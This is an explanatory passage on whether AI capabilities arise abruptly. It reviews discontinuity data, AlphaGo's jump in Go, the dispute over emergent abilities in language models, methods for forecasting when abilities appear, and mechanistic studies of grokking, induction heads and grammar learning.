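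A comment from an AI Impacts researcher allows a rough check of Sempere's guess. The two surveys had eight technologies in common, and Sempere had marked seven of them as plausible big jumps. AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and clear. If three sevenths of Sempere's 12 cases were real jumps, the rate would be about 10 per cent, close to his guess, though seven cases is a very small sample. Sempere also counted whole technologies, while AI Impacts counted individual measures. A technology such as aviation has dozens of measures, any of which might jump, so the rate should be higher for whole technologies than for single measures.

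Sempere raises his estimate for AI to about 30 per cent, partly because the language model GPT-3 may have been a jump, but says he did not do this in a principled way. That figure covers the whole history of the field, so the chance of a jump at one particular moment, such as when AI reaches human level, would be lower unless something about that moment made a jump more likely.

### Reasons to treat AI as an exception

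One such reason would be that there is a single simple algorithm for intelligence that nobody has found yet, as Byrnes expects. Researchers might find a simple algorithm in one step, and if it were very valuable, that step would be enormous. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. To expect one here, we would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other simple inventions.

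The evidence from language models is mixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested how much computing power various improvements to training had saved. Most saved little, and together they gave less than a tenfold saving, about a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of computing power. Two changes saved much more. One replaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both save more as training runs grow, so their benefits increased as developers bought more computing power.

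A few ideas can therefore account for most of the progress without causing a jump when they first appear. But if such an idea arrived late, when developers already had huge amounts of computing power, much of its benefit could appear at once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that large jumps are rare where thousands of researchers work on many small problems, since a breakthrough in one has little effect on the total, but it accepts that a new technique could be a sudden improvement on what came before.

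Cheap copying is a weaker reason to expect a jump. Once a company has one human-level AI, it could soon run a huge number of copies, which might look like a jump in the world's total intelligence. But AI Impacts points out that all software is cheap to copy. When a better audio player comes out, it spreads to millions of computers, but each of them already had a slightly worse one. Copying therefore only magnifies a jump that has already happened. This argument assumes that a slightly worse system is already in wide use. Language models now fill that role, but a system built on a very different method might have no such predecessor.

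AI's skills are also uneven. A machine that replaces a person has to be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to use everywhere, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when the cars became common. AI Impacts replies that the same should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, and that people can often use a machine's strengths before it replaces them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, though they can't use a computer's reaction time while still steering themselves.

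*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows how uneven skills could make the benefits of AI arrive unevenly. It models a job as a series of steps, in which an AI can carry out neighbouring steps as a "chain" without a person in between. Suppose an AI can do five steps out of ten. If they are steps one to five, a person might need to check the work once, but if they are every other step, the person has to take over five times. Learning one missing step can therefore save far more work than learning another. In this model, the economic value of AI could stall and then rise quickly while its abilities improved smoothly.

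### Paying to cross a threshold

Threshold effects could also turn steady technical progress in AI into a sudden jump in economic value or power. For example, improvements to a boat make no difference to people who want to reach the next island until the boat can travel that far.

AI Impacts replies with a hypothetical example. Suppose guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fired them at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful. If an ordinary gun is worth $100, the fast one is worth $10,000. Manufacturers will build the fast gun as soon as they can do it for less than $10,000, even if it costs $9,000, rather than wait for gradual progress to reach that speed. Bullet speed then jumps fivefold, but the value a buyer gets for each dollar rises only from $1 to $1.11. Speed jumps because people care about reaching the threshold, while value for money rises much less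 because the fast gun costs so much more.

The prices of nuclear weapons fit this pattern. Explosive power per kilogram jumped in 1945, but power per dollar apparently did not. Power per dollar improved later. A 2013 plan implied a cost of roughly $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, although some of those weapons may have been refurbished old ones. The history fits less well. The argument assumes that developers can see the threshold and start paying to cross it as soon as it is worthwhile. Grace points out that a few years before the bomb, even physicists generally thought it impossible, so nobody had considered the investment and turned it down. Once governments took the idea seriously, they immediately judged it worth a sizeable fraction of national income. The similar cost of nuclear and conventional explosives may therefore be partly a coincidence.

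AI Impacts describes its reply as theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The reply also covers only value for money. An army that paid $9,000 for each gun would have got poor value but could still have won the war. Similarly, a jump in an AI system's ability matters to anyone worried about what the system could do, even if its developer paid full price for the jump.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

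The most disputed jump in AI came in the board game Go. In January 2016 the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Some experts had expected such a win to take another decade.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) argues that much of the jump came from greater effort. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on its rival program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best older programs. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was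 off by one year.

So AlphaGo may have been a few years early, but it was well short of a ten-year jump. The extra spending also helps explain how it could break the trend with little new technology, as Yudkowsky noted. Outsiders can ask what would happen if a rich company took an interest, so a jump in spending is easier to foresee than a jump in ideas, though the result was just as sudden for other Go programmers.

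Brundage's analysis is also relevant to the last proposed reason for an exception, competition with humans. More hardware alone took AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. He infers that human players may occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill. Programs that play Atari games were also near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before their average score rose to about six times the human score. This is some of the evidence AI Impacts said would make it reconsider, although most jobs, unlike games, have no single score.

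A later version, AlphaGo Zero, improved through a change of method. The World Economic Forum (2017) explains that it combined two neural networks into one and learned entirely by playing against itself, starting from random moves. The earlier AlphaGo had begun by studying human experts' games. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that by October AlphaGo Zero could beat that version in 89 games out of 100. That is a lead of about 360 Elo points, or roughly what chess programs used to gain in eight years.

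AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. Some people regard it as a jump in the ability to play several games with one method. AI Impacts has not investigated this, and it questions whether anyone had tried hard to improve that ability before.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. But its data, the smoothest long record in AI, come from a Swedish list that tests programs on standard hardware. The list omits AlphaZero, the program most likely to have broken the trend, because DeepMind never released it. Readers raised a similar objection to Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), part of a series that cited chess ratings as evidence of steady progress.

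## Do abilities appear suddenly as language models grow?

Language models allow a cleaner test of sudden progress than the history of chess or Go programs, because developers can train a series of models that differ mainly in size and give them all the same questions. As the models grow, their training loss falls smoothly, but their scores on particular tasks often don't improve smoothly. A score may stay near chance across several model sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers disagree about how much of this steepness comes from the models and how much from the scoring method.

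### Tasks that only larger models could do

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected cases from several model families and plotted each model's score on a task against its training compute. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the line through the smaller models' scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, counts 137 abilities on the 2022 paper's full list.

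Wei and colleagues looked at how well models could add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. Each model was given a couple of solved examples and a new problem in its input, with no extra training. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute, where the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, but their scores rose only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on more than the task, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

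Another task, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance. Because the scores stayed flat as the models grew, GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design was at fault and suggested trying one that reads text in both directions. Google later showed that more scale was enough when it trained PaLM, which kept the same general design and scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

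### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps are threshold effects created by strict marking. A ten-step task with the same independent chance of success at each step is again a useful example.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
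|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

When a model's accuracy on each step of ten-step problems rises from 70 to 95 per cent, it gets about a third more steps right but about twenty times as many final answers. A model with a loss of *ℓ* on each word or digit of an answer has a chance of e^(−*Lℓ*) of getting *L* of them right in a row, so the loss can fall smoothly as models grow while the score on long answers rises sharply.

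Short tests make abilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model that gets half its steps right will solve about one in a thousand ten-step problems, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems and seem to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The larger models seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted whole correct answers, but improvement was smooth when they counted wrong digits in the same outputs. They also set many more problems and found that even the smallest models got more whole answers right than expected by chance.

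Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported there appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a mark only if the output matches the right answer exactly. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives a mark only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. With two options, a model can go from no mark to full marks on a question when the probability it assigns to the right one rises from 49 to 51 per cent. They also produced artificial jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

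Three-digit addition shows how much of a jump this can explain. Krakauer and colleagues quote scores of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and the chances of getting each digit right are independent, the models got about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of single digits right. Even the two smaller models did much better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The largest model also had 13 times as many parameters as the next one, so some of the apparent suddenness comes from having no data between those sizes.

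### What smoother scoring leaves unexplained

Even if strict marking causes a jump, it may be the right way to mark work that is useful only when complete. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point about policy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. A government that wants to know when a model will be able to write working malicious software can't find out from a score that gives partial credit for nearly working software.

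Strict marking also doesn't explain every case. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability the models gave to the right answer was improving at sizes where the scores were still near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict the size at which the scores would start to rise sharply. They also pointed out that many of the tasks ask for a single choice, so errors can't accumulate over several steps. A model could still switch from the wrong answer to the right one on such a question when the probability it gives the right answer rises from 49 to 51 per cent. But a test contains many questions of varying difficulty, so these switches should happen at different sizes and produce a gradual rise in the overall score.

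Some abilities still appear abruptly under smooth scoring. The most systematic evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved steadily from the start as training loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next word or word fragment a probability of about 11 per cent.

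The four tasks that improved late were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, a similar exam in Chinese, and primary-school maths problems (GSM8K) in English and in Chinese translation. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model trained on a lot of text did as well as a larger one with the same loss. This helps explain why Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, could beat GPT-3, with 175 billion, on MMLU with less training compute. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this model design and mixture of text, and other families of models will have different ones.

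Du and colleagues rescored the two exams by the probability each model gave the right option. This smooth score also stayed flat until the loss fell below the threshold. They warn that another smooth measure, the Brier score, can be misleading. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. A model that gives 100 per cent to one of four options at random averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25 per cent gets 0.75. The second score is twice as good, although neither model has any information about the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's seemingly sudden abilities improved gradually, but some of that improvement may have come from less overconfident guessing.

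On the charts by Du and colleagues, scores climb gradually once the loss falls below the threshold, so these cases are changes in slope rather than jumps. Still, extending the flat part of the line would not predict the later scores.

### Identical training, different abilities

Charts of ability against size usually show one model at each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that failed almost completely.

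Averaging across training runs hides such a split. Suppose that models with the ability score 90 per cent and models without it score zero, and that 30 per cent of training runs gain the ability at a small size, 60 per cent at a medium size and 90 per cent at a large one. The average scores are then 27, 54 and 81 per cent, which looks like steady progress, although every model scores either zero or 90. A developer who trains one model at each size has about a one in four chance of getting zero, zero and 90, which looks like a sudden jump at the largest size.

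In the real experiment, the share of successful runs also grew gradually over most sizes. The one abrupt change was between networks with two layers of processing, which never succeeded, and those with three, some of which did very well. The task therefore required a minimum network size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Anyone who trained only one model at each size would probably have overestimated this minimum.

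The split persisted when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the hardest digit of each answer, so it is not an effect of strict marking. They found a similar split in real language models. Training these from scratch many times was too expensive, so they took a model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last layers with random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. One group of models scored near zero and the other scored 25 per cent or more. Guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU. The groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned to reply with one of the four options, which is a much simpler skill than knowing law or chemistry. All 80 models with 1.5 billion parameters learned to do this.

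A test of grammar gave a clearer result. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. One is the rule English speakers use, which moves the main auxiliary verb, so "my unicorn that can sing does move" becomes "does my unicorn that can sing move?" The other, cruder rule moves the first auxiliary. Most of the larger models applied the English rule every time, while a few never did. The smaller models mostly scored around 70 per cent because they applied neither rule consistently.

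Chance also affects when a model gains an ability during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the Pythia models, small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned to do it, while all models of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times.

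Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability that models gave to the correct next number. This is a smooth score, yet it jumped from almost nothing between one saved copy of a model and the next. The copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1 per cent of training. They trace it to a change in which earlier words the network draws on. This is the strongest evidence that some abilities really appear abruptly, but it comes from very simple tasks, each tested with a single prompt, and from models with under a billion parameters. Nobody has repeated the experiment with dozens of copies of a leading model, which would be extremely expensive.

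A model can gain single skills suddenly while its training loss falls smoothly, if the loss reflects a very large number of skills. If a model has an even chance of having learned each of 10,000 skills by a certain point in training, the total it has learned will be close to 5,000 and will typically vary by only about 50, or 1 per cent, from one run to another. A developer could predict the total very well but not whether the model had learned any particular skill. Baherwani and colleagues see their results as support for a theory of this kind.

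### The dispute over the word "emergence"

Some of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. Wei and colleagues made unpredictability part of their definition. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that the argument about scoring is aimed at this requirement, because an ability that becomes predictable under a different score no longer meets the definition. Du and colleagues instead call an ability emergent if models with a high training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Other researchers use the word for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

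Krakauer and colleagues object to all of these uses. In complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, emergence means that a system has become organised in a way that allows a much simpler description. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from a few quantities such as pressure, without following each molecule. Such a change can be gradual, and a sudden change isn't necessarily emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds its final loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence.

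A network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello may be an example of internal reorganisation, because it seemed to form an internal map of the board. There was no jump with size in this case. The evidence is also incomplete, because another study concluded that the "map" was a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

A phase change must have a small cause, though it doesn't require a simpler internal organisation. Many of the best-known examples of sudden abilities don't meet this requirement. PaLM, for example, gained its ability at Word in Context somewhere between 62 and 540 billion parameters, a range over which its training compute rose about tenfold. The Pythia models are better examples because they gained an ability within 1 per cent of their training.

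### Can anyone predict when an ability will appear?

Both sides of the dispute agree that total loss is predictable. Wei and colleagues note that it follows a smooth curve over a more than ten-millionfold range. But the model size or date at which a particular ability will appear is often not predictable, and choosing a smoother score doesn't fully solve the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that predicting performance on individual tasks remains difficult even with carefully constructed measures, partly because tasks improve in such different ways.

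Forecasting is much easier once models have started to improve at a task. Snell and colleagues cite an OpenAI forecast of a model's performance, based on models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They tried to solve a harder problem, predicting when models that all still perform at chance will begin to improve. They used fine-tuning, which is extra training for an already trained model on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models start to improve at a higher training loss than models that only see a few examples in their input. With more fine-tuning examples, improvement starts at an even higher loss. They measured this starting point for several amounts of fine-tuning data, then extended the curve back to almost none to estimate when models without fine-tuning would gain the ability.

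They tested this on four sets of questions where larger models were already known to succeed. On MMLU and the primary-school maths problems, they could predict when models would begin to succeed by using models trained with about a quarter of the compute required. On a test of grammatical judgement and one of common sense, they needed models with about half the compute required. PaLM had five times the compute of the largest models that had failed at Word in Context, so even a method that could predict across a fourfold increase in compute might not have been enough to foresee its success.

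Snell and colleagues also made a prediction they could not check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved fewer than 0.2 per cent of a set of hard programming problems. Using their method, the researchers estimated that such models would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

In November 2026, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more powerful method, which makes hard questions easier by giving the model part of a worked solution. The hint might be only the beginning of the solution, or the solution with a random share of its words hidden. Small models that score almost nothing on the original questions then start to get some right, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints get longer. A longer hint has much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers fit one S-shaped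 curve to hint length and model size, then set the hint length to zero to predict how a much larger model will do without help.

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran their most detailed test on a series of models called Delphi, using the same primary-school maths problems. Without hints, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5 and 2 per cent. When shown half the words of the solution, models trained with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7 per cent. The best forecasts used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution helped to choose each word of the answer. With these hints, the researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9 per cent. The standard method was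 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations barely improved its forecast.

Across several families of models and three sets of questions, hints cut the typical error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. This suggests that on these tests the models were getting closer to right answers long before their scores improved, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. Single skills could still be learned abruptly, since each test averages over many problems. Random variation also mattered. When most model sizes had only one training run, the average error on the maths problems rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

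These forecasts were about models that already existed. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every question, so it is hard to apply to problems that people have not yet solved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, warns that testing a model partway through training offers limited assurance about the finished model if a little more training can add an ability. Every method also requires someone to have thought of the ability and written a test for it, and Wei and colleagues doubted that anyone knew the full range of tasks that language models could already perform.

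## What happens inside a network when it gains an ability?

Researchers save copies of a network throughout training and examine its parts to learn what changes inside it when it gains an ability, since test scores show only when the ability appears. They have studied clock arithmetic, pattern copying and grammar in particular detail. All three abilities appeared abruptly, but in the arithmetic networks the mechanism behind the ability had been growing for thousands of training steps before any test score changed.

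### Grokking

In clock arithmetic, numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit. On a 97-hour clock, 90 + 10 = 3. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters to divide on such a clock. They showed it half of all possible problems with their answers and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbols themselves indicated that 5 comes after 4.

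The network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving unseen ones until about step 100,000. Its score on those was nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late shift from memorising to generalising "grokking". The shift was not instantaneous and may have taken several hundred thousand steps. It looks steepest on a logarithmic chart, where the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is only as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000.

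The delay between memorising and generalising depended strongly on the amount of data. In a related task, when networks trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the problems, each percentage point less data made them take 40 to 50 per cent longer to generalise. At that rate, a cut from 30 to 25 per cent makes the wait five to eight times as long. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network does during the wait. Theirs had a single layer and learned addition on a 113-hour clock from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible problems. Once trained, it turned each number into an angle and added the angles. To score a possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b*, it used waves of the form

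cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

Each wave reaches its peak of 1 only at the right answer, but some wrong answers score 0.998. The network added up waves for five values of *k*. Their near misses fall on different numbers, so the right answer had a clearly higher total than any other. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five waves, the network did no better than chance. When they instead removed everything else, it did slightly better than the intact network.

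They then went back to the saved copies and measured how well each one did with only the five waves, and how well it did on the training problems without them. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Epochs | Inside the network | Score on training problems | Score on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorised answers build up | Rises to nearly perfect | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The waves grow alongside the memorised answers | Stays nearly perfect | Low |
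| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Stays nearly perfect | Rises suddenly to nearly perfect |

The training procedure included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller parameters. A network can solve every problem using the waves with smaller parameters than it needs for memorising, so weight decay gradually replaced memorising with the waves. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked. The score therefore rose suddenly because a mechanism that had grown smoothly for 8,000 epochs crossed a threshold.

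The choice between the two methods can still depend sharply on the amount of data. Memorising takes more of the network's resources with every extra example, while a general rule takes the same amount however many examples it covers. Above some number of examples, the rule is therefore more efficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when its training continues on far fewer examples.

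It is less clear how much grokking matters for large language models. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on arithmetic, which suggests that it depends on the training set-up. Language models train on far more data and make far fewer passes through it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to training on that scale.

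### Induction heads

A transformer uses components called attention heads to draw information from selected earlier words. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that work together to copy a pattern. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and reaches the word "Mrs" again, these heads help the model predict "Dursley".

1. A head in an earlier layer has attached to each word a record of the word before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that it came after "Mrs".
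2. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, looks for a word that came after "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it.

The procedure works for any pair of words, including random ones that never appeared together in the model's training data. It therefore lets a model pick up a pattern from its input without further training.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token (a word or word fragment) of a passage than the 50th. A model that uses earlier text well should improve as a passage goes on. In models with more than one layer, this advantage was below 0.15 units of loss until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it stayed. In terms of probability, the extra text made the right token at most about 16 per cent more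 likely before the change and about 49 per cent more likely after it. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covered perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of training for the large models.

The change also produced a small bump in the otherwise smooth curve of total training loss. That curve averages over many thousands of words, so a narrow skill such as arithmetic would barely affect it, but copying patterns helps with text of every kind. Copying also causes new mistakes. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

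Two experiments suggest that the heads caused the improvement. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, because one head must use another's output. Olsson and colleagues added one adjustable number to each head, which let it mix in information about the previous word. One-layer models then gained the ability, and deeper models gained it earlier than usual. When the researchers disabled the induction heads in small models built only from attention heads, the models lost almost all the benefit of earlier text.

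The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 saved copies of each model and did not disable any of the models' attention heads. Perhaps those models learned at that point to combine layers in general, which made induction heads and several other mechanisms possible at once.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reproduced the transition in a simpler task, where a network had to choose the correct label from examples it had just seen. The network first learned to pick at random between the two labels in those examples. Its loss then dropped suddenly as the copying mechanism formed, and its accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. The loss can drop suddenly even when no single part of the network changes suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became better at copying, but their combined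 effect was abrupt.

### Grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) watched BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, learn English grammar. They trained it on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds. When the hidden word is "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, "builds" and "ugly" are especially useful clues because they are grammatically linked to it.

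The researchers tracked how well the model's attention heads picked out the grammatical links that linguists had marked in newspaper articles. They also tracked the model's score on BLiMP, a test made of pairs of similar sentences of which only one is grammatical, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Attention to grammatical links formed abruptly during a steep drop in the loss and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and the grammar score began to rise steeply only after the levelling off. Both changes also appeared when the researchers used smooth measures, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them.

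To test whether the attention pattern was necessary, Chen and colleagues penalised some models for attending to grammatically linked words and rewarded others for it. They compared the models after 100,000 training steps.

| Attention to linked words | Prediction loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |
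| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

The penalty prevented the abrupt rise in grammatical ability. This is better evidence than timing alone, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. But a score of 67 per cent is well above guessing, so the models had other ways to get many sentences right. The penalty also made it harder for the models to use the most informative words in a sentence, which probably harmed them in ways unrelated to grammar.

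A short delay did no harm and helped slightly at first, but a long one was hard to reverse. Models under the penalty began to adopt a different strategy around step 6,000. If the researchers lifted the penalty after that change, attention to grammatical links never formed in its usual abrupt way. Lifting it during the change produced the worst models. The abilities a network gains can therefore depend on what it learned first.

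### Why does learning go in steps?

One explanation is percolation, in which separate pieces of knowledge suddenly join up. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tested this with an invented language of 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A man could walk, for instance, but a telephone could not. A small transformer learned to write sentences in this language, unscramble them and build them from given words.

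The network learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around step 1,000, it went from almost never to almost always choosing subjects, verbs and objects that belonged together. Shortly afterwards, it improved sharply at the other two tasks. It took much longer to learn which descriptions fitted which things. Using only the pairs it had seen, the network could have scored at most 20 per cent on matching descriptions to things, but it eventually reached 30 to 35 per cent, so it must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

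Such an inference follows a chain of links. If the training text says that men walk, that lawyers walk and that men are tall, a learner can guess that lawyers may be tall. If links appear at random between 1,000 things and 1,000 properties, the standard mathematics of random networks gives the share of these items that belong to the largest connected group.

| Links seen | Share of all possible pairs | Items in the largest group |
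|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | almost none |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | very few |
| 1,100 | 0.11% | 18% |
| 1,500 | 0.15% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 0.20% | 80% |

Below 1,000 links, the items form many small groups. Above that, the groups merge quickly, although each new link adds no more information than the one before. The largest group grows steeply from almost nothing but does not jump in size, so percolation is a continuous transition, like the magnetisation of cooling iron.

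The theory also predicts that the threshold is the square root of the number of things times the number of properties, so a language with four times as many properties should need twice as much training before generalisation begins. Lubana and colleagues found this pattern for descriptions. But for unscrambling sentences, four times as many properties required about eight times as much training, and they could not explain why. Real text also lacks such tidy classes. Percolation remains a promising explanation, but researchers have tested it mainly on toy problems.

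Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a more general explanation. Many different settings of a network's parameters produce exactly the same behaviour. A crude solution usually works across a wide range of settings, while a more accurate one needs them to be just right. An idealised learner that considers every possible setting will prefer the solution with the lowest value of

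*nL* + *λ* ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average loss and *λ*, the local learning coefficient, is higher for solutions that work in a narrower range of settings.

Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a crude one, but a *λ* 10 higher. The two are equally probable at about 9,100 examples. At 8,600 examples the crude solution is about 100 times as probable as the accurate one, and at 9,650 the accurate one is ahead by a similar factor. So 12 per cent more data replaces one solution with the other, even though the accurate solution's advantage grows smoothly with each example.

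Real training moves from one setting to the next without covering them all, so the formula may not describe it well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that estimates of *λ* do change when known structures form in transformers during training. But researchers have matched these changes to events only afterwards, and nobody has yet used *λ* to predict a transition.

### How do abrupt gains make a smooth curve?

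A network's total loss can fall smoothly even when it gains each skill abruptly, because the loss averages over so many skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues derive the shape of this curve in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assume that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a quantum or lacks it and learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so the *k*th skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/*k*^(*α*+1). Under these assumptions, the avoidable loss left after a network learns *n* skills is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*α*, which is a smooth curve.

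When *α* = 1, the tenth skill is needed a hundredth as often as the first. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time it takes to learn a skill is proportional to its rarity, so if a network learns the first in 1,000 steps, it would learn the tenth at step 100,000.

| Skills learned | Training steps | Avoidable loss remaining | Reduction from the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 39% | 61 points |
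| 10 | 100,000 | 5.8% | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 10 million | 0.6% | 0.006 points |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.06% | 0.00006 points |

Every row ends with an abrupt gain, but only the earliest gains would be visible on a chart of total loss. Learning the hundredth skill removes about 1 per cent of the remaining loss, and learning the thousandth removes about 0.1 per cent.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a network on 500 small tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones, without being given their positions. The frequencies of the tasks followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. The network learned each task suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while its average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

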